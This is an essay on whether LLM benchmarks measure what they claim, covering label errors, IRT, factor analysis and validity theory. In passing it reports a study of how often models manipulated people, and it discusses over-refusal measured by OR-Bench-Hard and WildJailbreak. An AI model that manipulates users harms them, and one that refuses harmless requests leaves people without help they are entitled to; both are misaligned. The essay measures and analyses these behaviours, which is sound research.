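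Other recent results are mixed. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that the models it covers, all recent at the time, each lost some accuracy on GSM-Symbolic or GSM1k. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the researchers added irrelevant context, and the stronger models mostly coped with rewording and reformatting. The claim that language models in general can't ignore an irrelevant clause is therefore out of date, even if it fairly described many models in 2024.

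*GSM-SEM* (2026) presents a way to rewrite a problem's story while keeping the final answer. Researchers can repeatedly generate new versions without working out new answers. But a model that recognises the original problem might still recall its answer, so the method seems better suited to testing how models handle new wording than to detecting memorisation.

### Capable models marked wrong

Errors in a test can also lower a model's score. Gema and colleagues (2025) estimate that 6.49% of the questions in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU contain an error, such as a wrong reference answer or no clear answer. If a perfect model were marked wrong on all of these, it would score about 93.5%. A score well above that would be suspicious, because the model might have memorised the wrong reference answers.

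GSM8K has a similar problem. Chizhov and colleagues cite Vendrow and colleagues (2025), who found serious errors in at least 5% of its items, including wrong answers, contradictions and ambiguous wording. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, the four OpenAI models all scored between 94.2% and 95.2% on the full GSM8K test, close to the highest score that such errors would allow. On the problems with two added clauses, the same models ranged from 72.4% to 94.0%, a clear difference in ability that the full test could no longer detect.

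Even a small share of bad items can hide a large difference between strong models. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong reference answers, and every strong model is marked wrong on all of them. If one model makes 5 real mistakes on the other items and another makes 25, they score 94.5% and 92.5%. The scores look almost equal, although the second model makes five times as many real mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues have released GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the GSM8K test set, which should make such differences easier to see.

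In open-ended tasks, a reference answer can be poor without being wrong. Chizhov and colleagues cite the summarisation benchmark XSum, for which Liang and colleagues found that people preferred model-written summaries to the reference summaries. A metric based on similarity to the reference would penalise a model for writing a better summary.

A capable model can also lose marks because of format requirements. The programs that score GSM8K often take the last number in the response as the answer, so a model that correctly wrote "624 pages a year, which is 12 a week" would be scored as answering 12 instead of 624. Zhang and colleagues had people read the badly formatted answers of several models on GSM8K and GSM1k, and found no major change in their conclusions. This suggests that formatting errors did not seriously distort their comparison of the two tests, but other benchmarks have stricter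 formats. In Bean and colleagues' review, 21.1% of benchmarks required structured output, such as JSON (a data format), in at least some items.

In the invented example at the start of the section, a format that the model followed correctly on 90% of items would multiply its score by another 0.90, lowering it from 68.4% to 61.6%. The effect can be much larger. When Długosz and colleagues changed the wording and layout of the solved examples, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell sharply and many of its answers were blank. They suggest that the model couldn't follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time, so it failed at both. Bean and colleagues recommend letting models try again after a formatting error, so that a misplaced bracket doesn't count as a failure of reasoning.

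## What patterns of scores reveal about the abilities tested

Researchers can also test a capability label without altering any items, by comparing many models' scores across many tests. If the label is accurate, scores should agree between tests of the same capability (convergent evidence) and agree less between tests of different ones (discriminant evidence). From the items each model gets right, researchers can also estimate how many separate abilities would account for the pattern.

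### Benchmarks with the same label

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) compared tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a person who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can follow "jump twice" on first hearing it. In SCAN, one of the datasets, a model turns commands like "turn left after jump twice" into a list of actions. The designers divide the commands into training and test items, a division called a split, so that the test contains unfamiliar combinations.

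Sun and colleagues trained six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets and used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly the models ranked on each pair of splits. The average was only 0.22, which means that, on average, about six of the 15 possible pairs of models were ranked in the opposite order. Retraining a model changes its score a little, so some disagreement is unavoidable, but tau was much higher, at 0.76, when models were retrained on the same split. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7.

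The language model BART got 78.6% of the new combinations right on a dataset called COGS, but 0.4% on the SCAN split that tests new uses of "jump". T5, a similar model, scored 82.9% on COGS and 95.0% on the SCAN split. Someone who saw only the COGS results would think the two models were about equally good at compositional generalisation.

The models' rankings depended more on where the sentences came from than on how compositionality was defined. Splits of datasets written by people had an average tau of 0.54 with each other, compared with 0.22 for splits of datasets generated by rules. Splits that shared a definition but not a dataset hardly agreed. Many of the highest values were between a compositional split and an ordinary random split, which suggests that the scores largely reflected how well a model handled a particular kind of data. The comparison included only six models, and on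 some SCAN splits nearly all of them scored close to zero, so their order on those splits means little. But the results are a good reason not to describe a score on any one of these tests as a measure of compositional generalisation in general.

Two tests of the same capability can also disagree because of how researchers run them. *BenchBrowser* (2026) points out that different metrics and scoring rubrics can change the rankings. Desai and colleagues found an example when they compared their rankings with HELM's on 14 shared benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.25 on the four benchmarks where the model had to write an answer that exactly matched a label, and 0.74 on the other ten. HELM shows models solved examples and Desai and colleagues didn't, which probably affected how models formatted their answers. Each correlation is very rough because the check used only three models. Desai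 and colleagues dropped the four benchmarks, along with four others on which scores were too high to separate the models, and analysed the remaining 48.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports an analysis by Desai and colleagues in which safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. It also describes a study by Zaman and colleagues (2026) that measured how often six models manipulated people in six test environments. The rankings from different environments had an average correlation of 0.055, so a model's rank in one environment barely predicted its rank in the others.

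Strong agreement between benchmarks can also be misleading. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* notes that two persuasion tests might agree only because both track general capability. Perlitz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of models matters too. If a researcher compares five very weak models with five very strong ones, almost any two benchmarks will seem to agree.

### Gains on one coding benchmark

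Scores on two benchmarks can correlate across models even if the benchmarks test different abilities, because something else may raise both scores. Among children, for example, foot size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. A stricter check is to train a model to do better on one benchmark and see whether it improves on the other.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the project's code to fix each one. Developers often cite scores on it as evidence of general coding ability.

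Shibaev and colleagues tested seven publicly available models that other teams had trained on records of solving such problems. The tests were three tasks using code from Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, and LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. If training had made the models better programmers, they should have improved at least on the Django tasks. The table shows the percentage of items solved by the four models based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

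| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a function | Finish a function | Repair a function | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, before the extra training | 7.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | 37.2 | 66.6 | 48.8 | 13.9 | 25.8 |
| Skywork-SWE | 38.0 | 68.8 | 57.7 | 41.8 | 27.3 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2 | 66.6 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 25.2 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 34.4 | 67.4 | 58.2 | 40.7 | 29.6 |

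Across the seven models and the four other tests, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons and rose in 10. Six of the rises were in writing a function, where every model but one improved slightly. The training may have helped a little with that task, although the largest gain was 4.7 points on 359 items, with one attempt at each. Some of the largest falls, including OpenHands LM's fall on repair, came from models that sometimes failed to follow the instructions.

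Shibaev and colleagues also trained models on each Django task separately. Every model improved on the task it was trained on, but scores on the other tests rose in only 5 of 18 comparisons. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to complete functions raised its score on that task from 60.2% to 74.7% and lowered its score on repair from 47.4% to 24.5%.

These results are strong evidence against treating a gain on SWE-bench as a gain in coding generally, at least when it comes from this kind of training. The models may still have improved at searching through a project and using tools, which fixing a reported problem involves but the Django tests did not require. Shibaev and colleagues accept that the leading models have become better at many kinds of coding, and that benchmarks can detect large differences in ability. They are more worried about choices between models with similar scores. Qwen3-32B,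 for instance, beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench by 23.0% to 7.0%, but lost to it on completing functions by 43.5% to 60.2%.

### Item response theory

A ranking uses only total scores, which don't show which items each model got right. Item response theory (IRT) uses the individual answers. Its most common form in this literature, the two-parameter model, gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly:

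P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of getting the item right. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how quickly that chance rises as ability increases.

Suppose a model has an ability of θ = 1 and an item has a difficulty of *b* = 0. If the item's discrimination is *a* = 1, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If *a* = 2, it is 0.88. A weaker model with θ = −1 would have probabilities of 0.27 and 0.12. The item with *a* = 2 therefore separates the two models by 76 percentage points, compared with 46 for the item with *a* = 1.

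Researchers estimate the abilities, difficulties and discriminations by using a program to find the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so researchers usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The equation doesn't specify which ability θ measures. It could be reasoning, skill at spotting the longest answer option, or anything else that makes a model more likely to get these items right.

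IRT can let researchers test a model with far fewer items, by picking the ones most informative about that model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's full score on several safety benchmarks from about ten well-chosen items, though such an estimate measures safety only if the full score does.

### Two abilities behind one score

The two-parameter model assumes that a single ability accounts for success on every item. *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt* calls this a strong and sometimes indefensible assumption, since a mathematics test might require both fluent calculation and an understanding of concepts. Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities. With two, the equation becomes

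P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *d*)))

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are how strongly the item depends on each ability, and a larger *d* makes the item harder.

Let θ₁ be knowledge and θ₂ be reasoning. Model A has θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0, and model B has θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 2. Both are evaluated on a benchmark in which half the items are fact questions that depend only on knowledge (*a*₁ = 1, *a*₂ = 0) and half are puzzles that depend only on reasoning (*a*₁ = 0, *a*₂ = 1). All items have *d* = 0.

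| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact questions | 88% | 50% |
| Puzzles | 50% | 88% |
| Whole benchmark | 69% | 69% |

Models A and B have the same score, but B is the better choice for someone who needs help with puzzles. Their individual answers reveal the difference, because they succeed on different items. If every item depended equally on knowledge and reasoning, A and B would have the same chance of success on each one, and their answers couldn't be used to tell them apart. The answers also couldn't be used to separate knowledge from reasoning if models with more knowledge always had correspondingly better reasoning.

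The equation also adds the abilities together, which assumes that enough knowledge can make up for poor reasoning. This is doubtful for an item that requires a model to know a fact and then draw an inference from it, since failing at either should make its answer wrong.

### Safety and reasoning in BenchMIRT

*BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the research institute Ai2, applies multidimensional IRT to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and MATH, are meant to measure general reasoning, and the other ten come from a suite of safety tests. Without using these categories, the analysis found two main dimensions, which matched reasoning and safety. The same two dimensions appeared every time the researchers repeated the analysis.

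The scores vary along two dimensions, as we'd expect from a collection of reasoning tests and safety tests, but some benchmarks aligned with the unexpected one. BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, aligned much more closely with reasoning than with safety. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. To answer it, a model has to keep track of who is who and rely on the evidence given. A low score may therefore reflect poor reasoning rather than reliance on stereotypes.

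An earlier study supports this finding. According to Kearns, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on tasks from HELM and found that BBQ belonged to the same group as the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. But the scores could rise together even if BBQ's questions needed little reasoning, because developers whose models reason well may also do more to train them out of stereotypes.

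WMDP tests dangerous knowledge, such as how to misuse a biological agent, and counts a refusal or a failure to answer as the desired result. Its scores were also more closely associated with reasoning than with safety, but here the models that reasoned better scored lower. A model can do well on WMDP because it declines to help or because it doesn't know the answer, and only declining gives much reassurance about a more capable successor.

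Some benchmarks contain groups of items that measure different things. WildJailbreak mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that test whether a model refuses too much. The harmful requests aligned with safety, and the harmless ones with reasoning. In HarmBench, requests for phishing emails aligned with safety much more than requests for copyrighted song lyrics did. An average over such different items is hard to interpret, though Ai2 doesn't conclude that these benchmarks are faulty, since each part may be useful.

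### Does MMLU mainly measure retrieval?

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) uses IRT to analyse the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to all 14,042 items in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. It concludes that a model's overall score mainly reflects its ability to retrieve facts, not its ability to reason.

Paquin and Jain first fitted a model with two abilities, one for STEM subjects and one for all others. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.965, so they share about 93% of their variance (0.965²). Paquin and Jain stress that the correlation is reliably below 1 and that the two-ability model predicted held-back answers better than a one-ability model. But the improvement was tiny. Across some 700,000 held-back answers, it raised the probability assigned to the answer a language model actually gave by an average of about 0.03% of its value.

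A low correlation wouldn't have supported the conclusion either, because dividing subjects into STEM and non-STEM doesn't separate reasoning from retrieval. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that college biology, which is in the STEM group, involves a lot of recall, while formal logic is in the other group. The high correlation also doesn't prove that MMLU measures a single ability, since knowledge and reasoning could be different abilities and still improve together from one model to the next.

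Paquin and Jain also tried to predict the difficulty of MMLU items from nine features of the question's text, such as the complexity of its sentences. Together, the features explained 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. Predictions from a small language model given each question and its options explained about 13%, and an item's subject alone explained slightly more. Paquin and Jain expected a low figure for the nine features because they capture an item's structure and not its content, but the result also means that we can learn very little from these features about what makes MMLU hard.

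The coefficients don't fit Paquin and Jain's expectation that retrieval matters most outside STEM. Two of the features, the rarity of the words and the share of names, were meant to measure how much a question depends on retrieving facts. Outside STEM, neither had any appreciable relationship with difficulty, with standardised coefficients of −0.010 and 0.001, where 0 means no relationship. The feature meant to measure the depth of reasoning had a coefficient of 0.115 there, higher than its 0.073 in STEM. The features are probably poor measures of both retrieval and reasoning, because a question about an obscure treaty can use common words. If they were good measures, these results would suggest that the non-STEM items depend more on reasoning than on retrieval.

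The practical evidence is weak too. Of the 50 models with the best overall scores, 22% were not in the top 50 for STEM alone, so a person choosing a model for scientific work might pick badly. But Paquin and Jain got 22.4% when they made the same comparison with random groups of subjects of similar size. The overall score is an imperfect guide to any group of subjects, and no worse for STEM than for the others.

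MMLU may still depend mainly on retrieval. The 2024 MMLU-Pro paper reports that asking models to reason step by step did little for their MMLU scores but greatly improved their MMLU-Pro scores. This is better evidence that MMLU depends on retrieval than anything in the IRT analysis. A direct test would give models the relevant facts along with each question and measure how much their scores rise.

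### Factor analysis and the general factor

Factor analysis also looks for hidden abilities, but usually works from whole scores instead of individual answers. It treats a model's score on each benchmark as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus an error specific to that benchmark:

score = λ₁*f*₁ + λ₂*f*₂ + … + error

Each *f* is the model's level on one factor. Each λ (lambda), called a loading, shows how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor.

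Suppose three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor and have nothing else in common. If the scores are standardised, the correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so the three correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Researchers observe the correlations and work backwards to the loadings. A benchmark's squared loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains. The average share here is (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49) / 3, or about 65%.

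The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this pattern. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), such a factor typically explains 40–60% of the variance in people's scores. The share is often higher for language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks.

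A single number can therefore predict much of a model's performance across benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each of 179 models one capability value and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty and a slope, much as in IRT. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, these values explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

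A dominant general factor makes it difficult to show that a benchmark measures anything specific. For example, a correlation of 0.8 between two mathematics benchmarks would not be evidence of a distinct mathematical ability if each also correlated at 0.8 with a history quiz. Differences between models that the general factor doesn't explain, such as Claude's unexpectedly high scores on SWE-bench, are more useful evidence of specific abilities.

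A general factor (*g*) in models' scores doesn't show that the models have a general intelligence. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a single capacity that causes the scores to rise together. Language models' scores could rise together for other reasons. Developers train the models on overlapping text, and later models tend to be better at everything because their developers aim to improve on earlier ones.

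### Model size as an explanation

Kearns argues that the general factor mostly reflects the size of the model. He analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Using ordinary factor analysis, he found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors together. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tended to score higher on this factor, and the logarithm of the parameter count explained 47% of the variation in those scores (R² = 0.474).

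Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. It has three steps:

1. The logarithm of a model's size raises each of its capabilities by a different amount.
2. Each capability also varies for reasons other than size.
3. The capabilities determine the scores through an S-shaped curve, which allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items, plus an error specific to each task.

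In this analysis, the dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns says the first involves simple counting and parsing, the second involves reasoning steps and an intuitive grasp of things like sarcasm, and the third involves many steps of reasoning. The third appeared mainly in the largest models. He concludes that the general factor had appeared only because model size was left out.

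Kearns's own comparisons suggest a different explanation. He also fitted a version that had the S-shaped curve but no information about size. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve was enough to remove the dominant general factor without information about size. The new factors still correlate with size, with R² values of 0.38, 0.55 and 0.42. Including size did improve the balance between fit and simplicity on two standard criteria.

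Kearns then tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a new task. He left out one task at a time, fitted the statistical model to the other 18, and used the weaker language models' results on the missing task to predict those of the strongest. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method by Ruan and colleagues (2024). The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Predictions based on size alone were worse than those of both methods on every task, with an average error of 3.56.

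That last result counts against treating the general factor as just a stand-in for size. A model's results on other tests predict its result on a new one much better than its number of parameters does. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained. Even if size caused all of the general factor, the factor could still be a real ability, just as children's reading and arithmetic are real skills even though both improve with age.

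Kearns rightly argues that if larger models do better on almost everything, two benchmarks can correlate strongly without measuring the same specific capability. Researchers who want to use such a correlation as convergent evidence should compare models of similar size or control for size in the analysis.

### Dependence on the sample

The dimensions that these methods find depend on which models researchers include. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a coding test), the leading component explained 92% of the variance in scores for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for models released from September 2024 to 2025, when developers had begun to train models specifically to reason. This might mean that models had become more specialised, but the first group had only eight models and the second only four, so Krakauer treats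 it as a suggestion that needs more data.

Judgements about individual items can change with the models too. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) flagged items that weaker models answered correctly more often than stronger ones, which may be a sign of an error in the item. It flagged 3.79% of the GSM8K items analysed when the six models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and 28.13% of the same items when the six came from different families. Many of the flags must therefore reflect differences between model families instead of faults in the questions.

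Large samples can also be less varied than they look. The 1,000 models in the MMLU audit included only 869 distinct ones, from 50 combinations of model family and size. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in their internal tests. Nobody has a random sample of language models, and it isn't clear what population such a sample would represent.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how many dimensions an analysis finds. BenchMIRT found a single safety dimension in a mixture of reasoning and safety tests. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks without any reasoning tests, one factor explained only 47% of the variance between models and fitted the data poorly. They needed three factors, which together explained 77%, and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

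The refusal factor shows why a single safety score can mislead. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A developer could raise a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more requests of every kind, or raise its OR-Bench-Hard score by making it refuse fewer.

The names of the other two factors are less convincing. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The contextual harm factor combines a health benchmark with AdvBench, another test of refusals. The groups also match the scoring methods. Language models judged the answers on all four benchmarks in the refusal group, a program searched for specific strings on both benchmarks in the contextual harm group, and other automatic scorers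 handled the two in the truthfulness group. The three factors may therefore partly reflect how researchers scored the answers, which would be construct-irrelevant variance.

### Names chosen by the analyst

Researchers name the factors that statistical methods find. They look at which tests have high loadings and choose a word that seems to fit, so different people can describe similar results differently. Burnell and colleagues called their largest factor "Comprehension". It covered tests as varied as HellaSwag, the summarisation benchmark XSum and the simple stories in bAbI, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.70. Ilić and Gignac found a factor that influenced every benchmark and named it after general ability. Kearns thinks both factors are really model size.

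Even with the same models and tests, different sets of factors can fit the data equally well. In the earlier example, model A had a knowledge of 2 and a reasoning of 0, and model B had the reverse. We could instead give both models an overall ability of 1, with a lean towards knowledge of 1 for A and −1 for B. Knowledge is then overall ability plus the lean, and reasoning is overall ability minus the lean, so every predicted answer stays the same. Whether we describe the models by two separate abilities or by a general ability and a speciality is a matter of convention. The direction of a factor is also arbitrary. In one of BenchMIRT's analyses, a *lower* value on the safety dimension meant a safer model.

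Researchers can reduce this freedom by deciding before the analysis which tests should measure which ability, so that the data can contradict their grouping. Ilić and Gignac used benchmark descriptions to sort the benchmarks into categories from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They may have sorted the benchmarks badly, or language models' abilities may not divide up the way people's do.

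## What would justify a capability claim

The poor fit that Ilić and Gignac found could count against the claim that a benchmark measures reasoning, depending on what makes such a claim valid. Psychologists have given three main accounts of validity, which Freiesleben compares as possible foundations for research on language models.

### Three accounts of validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who introduced construct validity in 1955, held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations among constructs and observable behaviour. For example, we might expect good reasoners to solve logic puzzles and have good working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), but not to be especially good at reading emotions. To validate a reasoning benchmark, researchers would write down expectations like these and check them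 against models' scores, without having to locate reasoning inside the models. Models that do well on the benchmark should also do well on working memory tests, but benchmark scores should be unrelated to scores on emotional intelligence tests.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane argued that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from scores. Anyone who uses a score must say what they take it to mean and what they will do with it, then defend the assumptions that connect the score to that meaning and use. For Messick, this defence also had to cover the ethical consequences of using the test. A firm that wants to use reasoning scores to choose a model for preparing tax returns would have to argue that the scoring program identifies correct answers, that the model would do as well on new items, that skill at those items carries over to tax rules, and that its clients can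 tolerate the remaining errors. A laboratory comparing two training methods could justify using the same scores with a much shorter argument.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a simpler but more demanding account in 2004. A test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A bathroom scale measures weight because people have weights and heavier people push the plate down further. To claim that a benchmark measures reasoning, researchers would have to show that models have a reasoning ability and that this ability produces the right answers. On this account, Shibaev and colleagues' coding experiments count against SWE-bench as a measure of general coding ability, because training raised the scores without much sign of a general improvement.

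### Freiesleben's case for a network

Freiesleben thinks Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. The causal account requires capabilities to exist inside a model, which is hard to show because researchers can so far trace only fairly narrow behaviours to a model's components. Defenders of the causal account could respond that we should stop attributing capabilities to models, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, since words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do.

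They could also say that a capability is just a pattern of behaviour. But that leaves out the causes, because one behaviour doesn't usually cause another. A model that does well on questions about what other people believe may also do well on logic puzzles, but success on one doesn't cause success on the other. This leaves only a set of correlations, much as in Cronbach and Meehl's network.

Freiesleben objects to Messick and Kane's approach because an argument about how to use a score can leave the meaning of "reasoning" unclear. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a network to support them. Freiesleben therefore treats the accounts as partly complementary, and expects Messick and Kane's approach to become more useful when attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores. That may already be happening, since policymakers read benchmark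 scores.

Freiesleben's procedure has four steps:

1. Define the network. Researchers choose the tasks that make up the capability, give each a weight, and state how the capability should relate to others.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. They check that its items represent the task, that independently built benchmarks for the task agree, and that scores predict any practical outcome they are supposed to predict.
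3. Check the relations. They combine the task scores into a capability score, calculate it for many models, and compare the correlations between capabilities with those the network predicts.
4. Resolve conflicts. If the scores and the network disagree, they revise one or both and check again.

For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, the theory that Ilić and Gignac's categories resemble. The network has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. The reasoning tasks include continuing a sequence such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, judging whether a conclusion follows from two statements, and planning several steps ahead.

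Suppose a model scores 80% on sequences, 70% on logic and 60% on planning, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Its reasoning score is 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 60, or 72%. Calling this number "reasoning" is only a proposal until researchers have checked the correlations. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, which would conflict with the theory. A benchmark with a single kind of problem, such as GSM8K, could supply at most one of the three component scores.

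### Objections to the network

CHC is a theory of human cognition, and Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate to other capabilities differently in language models. Freiesleben still wants to start with CHC so that the word "reasoning" keeps its usual meaning.

This is a problem if researchers later revise the network to fit models. Suppose they remove the link between reasoning and working memory. A high reasoning score would then no longer be evidence that a model can keep track of a long set of instructions, but many users would still assume that it can. A word other than "reasoning" might then be less misleading.

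The general factor in models' scores would make reasoning scores correlate with emotional-intelligence scores, although the network predicts no correlation between them. Even a good reasoning benchmark would therefore fail the check unless researchers first controlled for general ability.

Borsboom and colleagues object to the whole approach because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that if capabilities cause scores, they should also produce visible correlations, so agreement with the network is at least necessary. Even if there are no such causes, agreement gives us some reason to describe models in psychological terms.

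I think this reply underestimates shortcuts. If the correct option tends to be the longest one in several benchmarks, models that favour long options will do well on all of them, and the correlations may look as the network predicts. Shortening the correct options would expose the problem, but checking another correlation might not. A capability claim therefore needs both correlation checks and experiments that change the items.

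Borsboom and colleagues also doubt that a network can determine what a psychological term means, since several constructs might fit the same place in it. Freiesleben suggests that the networks in psychology may be too sparse. Psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, but researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model.

The hardest practical problem is deciding what to do when the scores contradict the network, because a failed prediction shows that some assumption is wrong but not which one. This is a version of the Duhem–Quine problem. Ilić and Gignac's result, for example, might be due to the benchmarks, the sorting or the theory.

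Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine learning researchers are still developing ways to validate them. That seems reasonable, but if researchers keep adjusting benchmarks until the scores fit a theory, the fit is no longer much evidence for the theory or the benchmarks. It would be safer to correct only faults they can identify independently of the theory, such as wrong reference answers, and then test the revised benchmark on new models.

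### Validity arguments and checklists

Building a whole network is too much work for a team that has made one benchmark. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, offer a smaller framework based on Kane's work. They argue that a test can only provide evidence of language understanding, not define it. The evidence concerns whether a system understands well enough for someone's purposes, under stated conditions such as the task, the skills involved and the source of the text.

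This leaves researchers free to choose the conditions, the metric and the checks they report, and they may choose the ones that support their claim. Sugawara and Tsugita therefore want them to answer a fixed list of 16 questions, grouped under six inferences that lead from test items to the use of a score. They illustrate the inferences with SQuAD.

| Inference | What researchers need to show | The case of SQuAD |
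|---|---|---|
| Domain definition | The items call for the relevant knowledge and skills | The designers labelled the reasoning in 100 questions, but comprehension also involves kinds they didn't list, such as causal reasoning |
| Evaluation | The scores reflect those skills | One measure of word overlap can't separate different skills |
| Generalization | The result would hold under similar conditions | Average scores fell sharply on similar questions about newspaper articles and product reviews |
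| Explanation | The named capability accounts for the scores | A distracting sentence in the passage made systems answer wrongly |
| Extrapolation | Scores agree with results on related tasks | A successful system should also do well on similar datasets, such as Natural Questions |
| Utilization | The scores are useful and safe for the intended purpose | SQuAD didn't address social bias or deliberate attacks, though later studies did |

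The table makes it easier to say exactly where a claim fails. For instance, the results on newspapers and reviews count against a claim about reading in general but not against one about Wikipedia articles. Sugawara and Tsugita don't expect any single test to satisfy every requirement, partly because some requirements conflict with each other. For example, more varied items may be less reliable.

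Liu and colleagues' Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design applies similar thinking to a benchmark's design. Bean and colleagues ended their review of 445 benchmarks with eight recommendations, each with its own checklist:

1. Define the capability and say what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that capability, controlling for side skills such as formatting.
3. Choose items that represent the task.
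4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Test for contamination and keep some items private.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Argue that the benchmark is valid.

Bean and colleagues suggest that designers state what a contested term excludes, such as "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". They also value error analysis as evidence about the test. If most failures on a reasoning benchmark come from misread tables, the benchmark needs changing. They want designers to publish their answers to the checklist and give a reason for any item they skip, but they don't expect every benchmark to meet every item.

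A benchmark could follow the first seven recommendations and still measure the wrong thing. The eighth requires an argument that connects the definition, the task, the items and the final claim. The GSM8K paper's argument is missing the step from school mathematics to logical reasoning.

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchHarness, a set of AI agents that can write part of this argument. It builds benchmarks on request and describes how solving each item requires the target capability. Most benchmark papers offer less explanation than this. Two people reviewed 50 items from each of 16 benchmarks and judged that at least 98% of each sample fitted the intended task, but people who review items one at a time can still miss artifacts like SNLI's.

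### Theories of capability

*Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that every benchmark score depends on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. Reporting average accuracy implies that all items are equally informative and that errors are random. Item response theory allows some items to be more informative than others. Other theories from educational testing treat capability as a set of separate skills.

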